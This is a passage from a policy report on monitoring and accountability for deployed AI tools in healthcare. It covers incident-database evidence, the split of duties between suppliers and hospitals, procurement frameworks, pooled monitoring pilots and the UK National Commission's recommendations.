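The other large study of compliance, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), looks at cases in which AI had already gone wrong. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. They removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance, which left 480 from 2020 to 2026. They then used automated analysis to search the reports for signs of practices that European and American frameworks expect, such as monitoring systems, reporting incidents and withdrawing the system.

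In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act describes. Organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of them (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the rest.

The 77.1% figure does not measure the share of deployers that broke the law, because the analysis used Article 72, which binds suppliers and did not yet apply when these incidents happened. Much of the sample was probably outside the article's scope anyway. By the paper's count, the EU's data protection law was relevant to only 219 of the 480 incidents.

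A lack of public evidence of monitoring is also only weak evidence that no monitoring took place. A news story about a wrongful arrest rarely mentions whether the police checked their face recognition software every week, so a keyword search of the story will find no mention of monitoring either way. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the public record may reflect poor reporting instead of poor governance. They reasonably argue that both weaken public accountability, but only poor governance leaves faults undetected.

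Like the public record of abandoned health IT projects, the database tends to miss faults that organisations quietly corrected. If organisations caught half of all faults themselves, and a fault they missed was 19 times as likely to become public as one they caught, they would have caught only 5% of the faults that became public, which matches the study's figure. The 19 is invented, but the example shows that the study's result is compatible with organisations monitoring fairly well.

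Records from inside organisations can look very different. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitors presumably caught most of the others. Cloud companies are unusually good at monitoring, and a crashed server is easier to detect than a biased decision, so this figure is no more typical than the 5%. People still had to report more than a third of the incidents, which supports prediction 5 in a setting very different from a hospital ward.

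Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on comparing incidents that organisations detected themselves with those that outsiders exposed. They rated 87.5% of the self-detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others, and conclude that internal monitoring is a strong indicator of good governance. They warn that organisations that monitor may also be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that the scoring itself creates much of the gap. Their test for compliance included how the incident came to light, so an organisation that found its own fault had, almost by definition, shown evidence of monitoring.

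Their figures on stopping systems are more informative. In 57.5% of the incidents, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. Keyword searches may have miscounted these cases too, but this figure should be less prone to undercounting, because a public report is far more likely to mention a product's withdrawal than monthly checks on it. The figure also fits the history of Cedars-Sinai, which suspended its ordering system when its doctors forced it to. Many organisations can evidently switch a system off when enough people are angry, but Article 26 would require them to do so on the basis of their own monitoring.

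Some deployers may be monitoring without keeping any proof. An opinion article, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, describes mid-sized companies that have a general record-keeping policy but cannot show that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Others offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. The article gives one practitioner's impression and no counts. Once Article 26 applies, national authorities will be able to ask a deployer for its logs and find out whether it was monitoring a system that failed, if it has not already deleted them.

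## Who should carry the duty when the supplier controls the system?

Many hospitals license their AI, so the law can make them responsible for overseeing software that only the supplier can repair. How much of the oversight loop a hospital can complete alone depends on who controls the model, the logs, the alert threshold and the updates. A licence for a deterioration score that runs on the supplier's servers typically divides control roughly as follows:

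| | Who usually controls it | What the hospital can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model and code | Supplier | Stop using it |
| Logs | Supplier has the software's logs; hospital has the patient records | Compare the scores it received with what happened to patients |
| Alert threshold | Hospital, within the supplier's limits | Trade missed cases for false alarms |
| Updates | Supplier | Test the score afterwards, if it knows about the update |

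When the score goes wrong, the hospital can restrict it to certain patients, tell staff to override it, or switch it off. To restrict it sensibly, the hospital has to know which patients the fault affects. Overriding works for false alarms, but when the score fails to flag a patient, staff see nothing to override. Switching the score off always ends the fault, but the hospital also loses the alerts that still work.

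None of these fixes the score, so the invented hospital Northgate had to wait for its supplier. Access to the code would not fully solve this problem, because under the AI Act a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties.

### When the supplier goes bankrupt

An evaluator told Nuffield Trust that one trust in England's chest imaging programme had to stop using its AI tool when the supplier went bankrupt. The trust could go back to working without AI because radiology staff in the programme still read every image themselves. A hospital that had cut the staff who read images because it had the tool would have found this much harder.

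A supplier's bankruptcy also makes it harder to investigate old errors. If a hospital learns that the AI missed a patient's cancer two years earlier, it may want to know whether other patients were affected. It would have only the outputs and logs it had saved, and nobody to ask how the model worked.

Supplier failures may not be rare. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* (Evans, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), which summarises a workshop on how the NHS buys AI, reports that most AI suppliers are small or medium-sized companies, which are more likely to fail, merge or be taken over. Funding for health care AI is often temporary, so a supplier can lose many contracts at once. A national programme that pays for dozens of trusts to start using AI together could create this risk when its funding ends.

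### What a contract can secure

A hospital has most influence over a supplier before signing a contract. NHS organisations make about £25 billion of their £30 billion in yearly outside purchases through framework agreements, according to Evans and colleagues. The organisation that runs a framework vets suppliers and sets the terms, and hospitals then buy from the approved list. One framework, backed by central funding, helped put AI for reading stroke scans into all 107 of England's stroke centres. Good framework terms could therefore cover small hospitals that would never have negotiated them alone.

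The workshop's participants said that buyers often get poor information. Suppliers hold back some details as commercially sensitive, and buyers suspect them of being evasive. Hospitals alter the national assessment forms to suit their own concerns but do not share the changes, for fear of looking like outliers. Suppliers then answer slightly different questions for each customer, and no hospital benefits from another's better questions. Nobody knows much about what monitoring will cost over the life of a contract.

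Evans and colleagues suggest that frameworks could hold each supplier's compliance documents, including clinical evidence and a model card (a summary of how a model works and where it performs poorly). That would spare a district hospital much of the work of vetting a supplier. However, framework hosts earn commission on the contracts, so they have a reason to keep suppliers on the list. The paper is based on notes from one workshop, and its contributors include people from companies that sell to the NHS. It is therefore better evidence of what frustrates buyers and sellers than of how often these problems occur.

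The most useful contract terms for oversight would give the hospital access to the logs, notice before each update and a deadline for repairs. A repair deadline is worthless if the supplier goes bankrupt and closes, so the hospital also needs to prepare in advance, for example by keeping its own copies of the logs and technical documents and testing a plan for working without the tool.

### Does dependence prevent correction?

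Prediction 6 is that organisations that depend less on their supplier are more likely to correct faults. Repair times support this. The Brigham fixed its own thyroid alert in a day, while Veterans Affairs waited months for Cerner to deal with the unknown queue in Spokane.

The comparison changes if it includes the time taken to detect each fault. The Brigham's fault lasted 39 months in total, whereas Spokane's queue still held lost orders after 20 months. Missing scans are easier to notice than missing alerts, but controlling its own software evidently did not help the Brigham notice that the alert had stopped.

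Dependence on a supplier also doesn't always delay repairs. Google's staff made changes quickly when they were on hand in the Thai eye clinics. Access to somebody who can and will change the software seems to be what matters, as in the abandoned health IT projects. An organisation can secure that access by owning the software, or perhaps through a good contract. Hospitals that write their own software also tend to have more engineers, so staffing may explain some of the advantage that prediction 6 attributes to independence.

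With that reservation, the prediction therefore holds for correction but not for the whole loop. Suppliers control the repair, while hospitals hold the evidence of local use and effects, so it is difficult to give either side the entire duty.

### The same duty for every deployer

The simplest rule gives all deployers the same duty, as Article 26 of the AI Act largely does for high-risk systems. The NHS also relies on local responsibility. Asked in a parliamentary question in March 2026 whether clinicians had adequate support for monitoring new AI tools after launch, the health minister Baroness Merron (2026) replied in the written answer *NHS* that the government had made no single, central assessment of this support. She said local NHS organisations were responsible for monitoring the tools, within national rules, and for acting when one did not work as intended. She acknowledged that the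 national guidance was spread across several documents and said the government was working on a more coherent approach.

There is a good argument for local responsibility. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, a University of Cambridge AI programme, argues that institutions should ask whether a system is being used safely "here, by these people, for this purpose". No supplier can answer that, because the evidence is inside the hospital. Giving every hospital the same duty also means that patients do not lose protection because their nearest hospital is small.

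But a duty doesn't create the staff or data to carry it out. Five days after Merron's answer, the evaluators of the chest imaging programme reported that many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor their tools. A hospital with five confirmed cases a month needs 14 months to notice a ten-point fall in sensitivity, and a stricter law can't shorten that time. If regulators enforced an equal duty rigorously, some small hospitals would give up useful tools. If they didn't, many hospitals would probably comply only on paper, as some employers may have done under New York's hiring law.

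### Lighter duties for small hospitals

Legislators could instead vary the duty with the size of the deployer or the risk of the tool. The case for a lighter duty on small hospitals depends on how much good a poorly monitored tool does.

Suppose a small hospital has five sepsis cases a month, and its tool gets one of those five patients treated sooner than doctors alone would have. Over 14 months, 14 patients benefit. If the tool's sensitivity drops by ten points at the start and the hospital doesn't notice for the full 14 months, the tool misses about seven more patients. Even if all seven are among the 14 it would have helped, the other seven still benefit. On these invented figures, the hospital's patients are better off with a badly monitored tool than with none.

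The result could easily reverse if the tool makes staff less watchful, because doctors who trust it may miss patients they would have caught unaided. A worse fault would also change the result. Supporters of strict duties can argue too that missed patients add up when many small hospitals use the same faulty tool without sharing data.

If the duty scales with risk, a dangerous tool is not exempt just because its owner is small. However, sorting tools by purpose, as the AI Act mostly does, leaves out how hard they are to monitor.

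Legislators could also assign different checks to different organisations. Small hospitals could be responsible only for simple weekly checks, such as whether a tool is running and receiving its inputs, while an organisation with more patients measures its accuracy.

### Proof of capacity before purchase

Before paying for a tool, a funder could require the hospital to prove that it can monitor it. NHS England's condition about baseline data in the chest imaging programme was a weak version of this, because it did not test whether a trust could keep producing the figures.

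Certification is another possibility. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has launched an AI certification that its leaders say will work for both major health systems and small rural clinics. Flexible standards make sense for such different organisations, but they may make it harder to tell what a certificate proves. A certifier can easily confirm that a hospital has a committee, a policy and a dashboard, but Northgate would have had all three while its faulty score kept running.

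A drill would be better evidence. An assessor could remove one input from a test copy of the score and measure how long the hospital took to notice, find the cause and decide what to do. This would test the people and the handovers between them. Leapfrog's medication test for American hospitals works on a similar principle. The supplier would have to agree to provide the test copy.

The main objection to any such requirement is that it favours hospitals that already have the most resources. Evans and colleagues warn that digitally mature organisations already benefit disproportionately from AI, which may widen inequalities within the NHS. A hospital that cannot meet the requirement would need money for an analyst or help from a neighbouring hospital. Otherwise, the rule would deny its patients useful tools as well as protecting them from faulty ones.

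### Duties for the supplier

A supplier that hosts a score for 200 hospitals can compare data across all of them, which no single hospital can do. If lactate results stop arriving from one hospital but continue from the other 199, the supplier could tell that hospital the same day, without knowing its patients' outcomes. One programme could run the check for every customer. A legal duty on suppliers to watch for such changes and report them would give small hospitals a service they could not afford themselves.

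The experience of Cerner's and Epic's customers is a reason to require suppliers to report faults rather than rely on their goodwill. A supplier risks losing sales by reporting a fault that customers may never discover on their own. Penalties for concealment would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

Supplier monitoring has gaps too. If the software runs on the hospital's own servers, the supplier sees only what the hospital sends. It cannot tell whether nurses ignore the alerts or whether a patient with a low score died at home. Heavy duties could also push small suppliers out of the market, leaving hospitals dependent on a few large ones.

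Many organisations therefore favour sharing the responsibility. According to Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026), a November 2026 brief from the American Medical Association gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, argues in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that managing AI's safety is not the responsibility of any one organisation. It also wants clear lines of accountability. Without them, a shared duty can easily go unperformed. To prevent this, a contract would have to specify who watches the inputs, who investigates, who may suspend the tool and how quickly the supplier must respond.

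### Pooled monitoring

Hospitals could also pool their monitoring. Twenty hospitals with five cases a month each would have 100 a month between them. If all 20 had the same fault, they could notice a ten-point fall in sensitivity in three weeks instead of 14 months. If only one had it, the combined sensitivity would drop from 90% to 89.5%, and by the same formula the group would need about 22,600 cases, or nearly 19 years, to notice. A pooled service would therefore also have to count each hospital's cases separately, and those counts would still be small.

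*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested part of this idea at two large NHS organisations. "Federated" means that each site processes its own patients' data and sends only summaries to a central dashboard, which avoids many of the privacy problems of sharing records. Researchers ran old chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI tools as if the tools were in use. As substitutes for confirmed diagnoses, the service tracked the images going in, the findings coming out, and how often human readers agreed with the AI.

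To check the images, the service turned each X-ray into a list of numbers and measured how far it lay from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site, but that count means little because the researchers had set the threshold to flag just under a tenth of them. Most of the flagged images were worth looking at, because they showed badly positioned patients, implants or other real problems with the image.

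For the findings, the service charted a running total of how far each tool's results departed from what patients' age and sex would predict. Lasting changes build up in this total, while random ones tend to cancel out. The charts signalled a change for four findings, three from one tool and one from the other. Each chart had about a 5% chance of signalling falsely, so if the researchers ran 80 charts, chance alone would have produced about four false alarms. The charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a tool would report a finding. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would reduce positive results by a ninth at most, so the charts would probably miss it.

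Four readers at each site then accepted or rejected the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at the first site but rose at the second, from about 70% to a little over 80% according to the statistical model. The readers at the second site were trainee radiologists fitting the work around clinical duties, while those at the first were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside. The trainees may have started deferring to the AI or learned when it was right, but the researchers could not tell which without confirmed diagnoses. No individual reader's change was large enough to trigger an alarm.

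The platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers tried to collect the second site's data after that, so they lost the data on images and findings and could not compare the two sites. A hospital investigating a fault that began in the spring would have the same problem by summer.

FAMOS is evidence that a shared service can run inside hospitals and show results from several suppliers' tools in one place. The study does not yet show that pooling catches faults sooner, because the researchers did not combine confirmed cases, encounter a known fault or test any corrective action. Several of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The study also does not establish who would act on a warning. A central analyst might see that one hospital's inputs had changed, but somebody at that hospital would still have to ring the laboratory.

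### What the UK commission recommended

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has proposed a combination of these options for the UK. The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, set up the commission in September 2025 as an independent adviser. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that in an earlier call for evidence with 761 responses, 73% of respondents disagreed that current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls are more likely than most to want change.

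The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's proposal for staged authorisation to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life, a way for the public to look up safety information about specific devices, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

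HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes how manufacturers, hospitals and health departments would share the duty. Contracts would set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both the manufacturer and the hospital, so that front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly, follow a set process for reporting deterioration and new risks, and face fines for breaking the rules. Health departments would provide an "AI readiness toolbox" for hospitals to assess themselves, and hospitals that shared their methods could access a collection of other hospitals' practices.

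This division fits the evidence on dependence fairly well, since it puts pressure on the companies that can repair the software and uses contracts to settle who does the rest. The proposals for hospitals look weaker, because a trust that doesn't know it has lost track of its tools is unlikely to discover this by assessing itself.

Staged authorisation could also make a model look safer than it would be in weaker hospitals. The early stages would involve partnerships with hospitals that can demonstrate readiness for AI. That is sensible for patients' safety, but the evidence for full authorisation would come from the hospitals best able to catch a fault. Weaker hospitals could buy the model once it was fully authorised, and its good record might depend partly on supervision they cannot provide. The MHRA could reduce this problem by including some ordinary district hospitals in the later stages,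 with outside help.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Draft MHRA guidance on managing changes to AI devices is due by December 2026, and a plan for carrying out all the recommendations is due by spring 2027 (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026). The government has promised only to explore staged authorisation. The MHRA has also opened applications for a third round of its AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulatory ideas with developers and hospitals. This round will cover monitoring after deployment.

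Accepting the recommendations does not settle who will pay for the analysts. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said in the MHRA's announcement the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

Some of the most widely used tools may also fall outside the new duties on manufacturers. HTN reports that, under current MHRA guidance, AI scribes are not medical devices if companies intend them only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device, which might cover some scribes. UW Health's scribe started suggesting the wrong diagnosis codes after a template change. Until the definition changes, a British hospital with the same problem would have to rely on its contract and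 its own checks.
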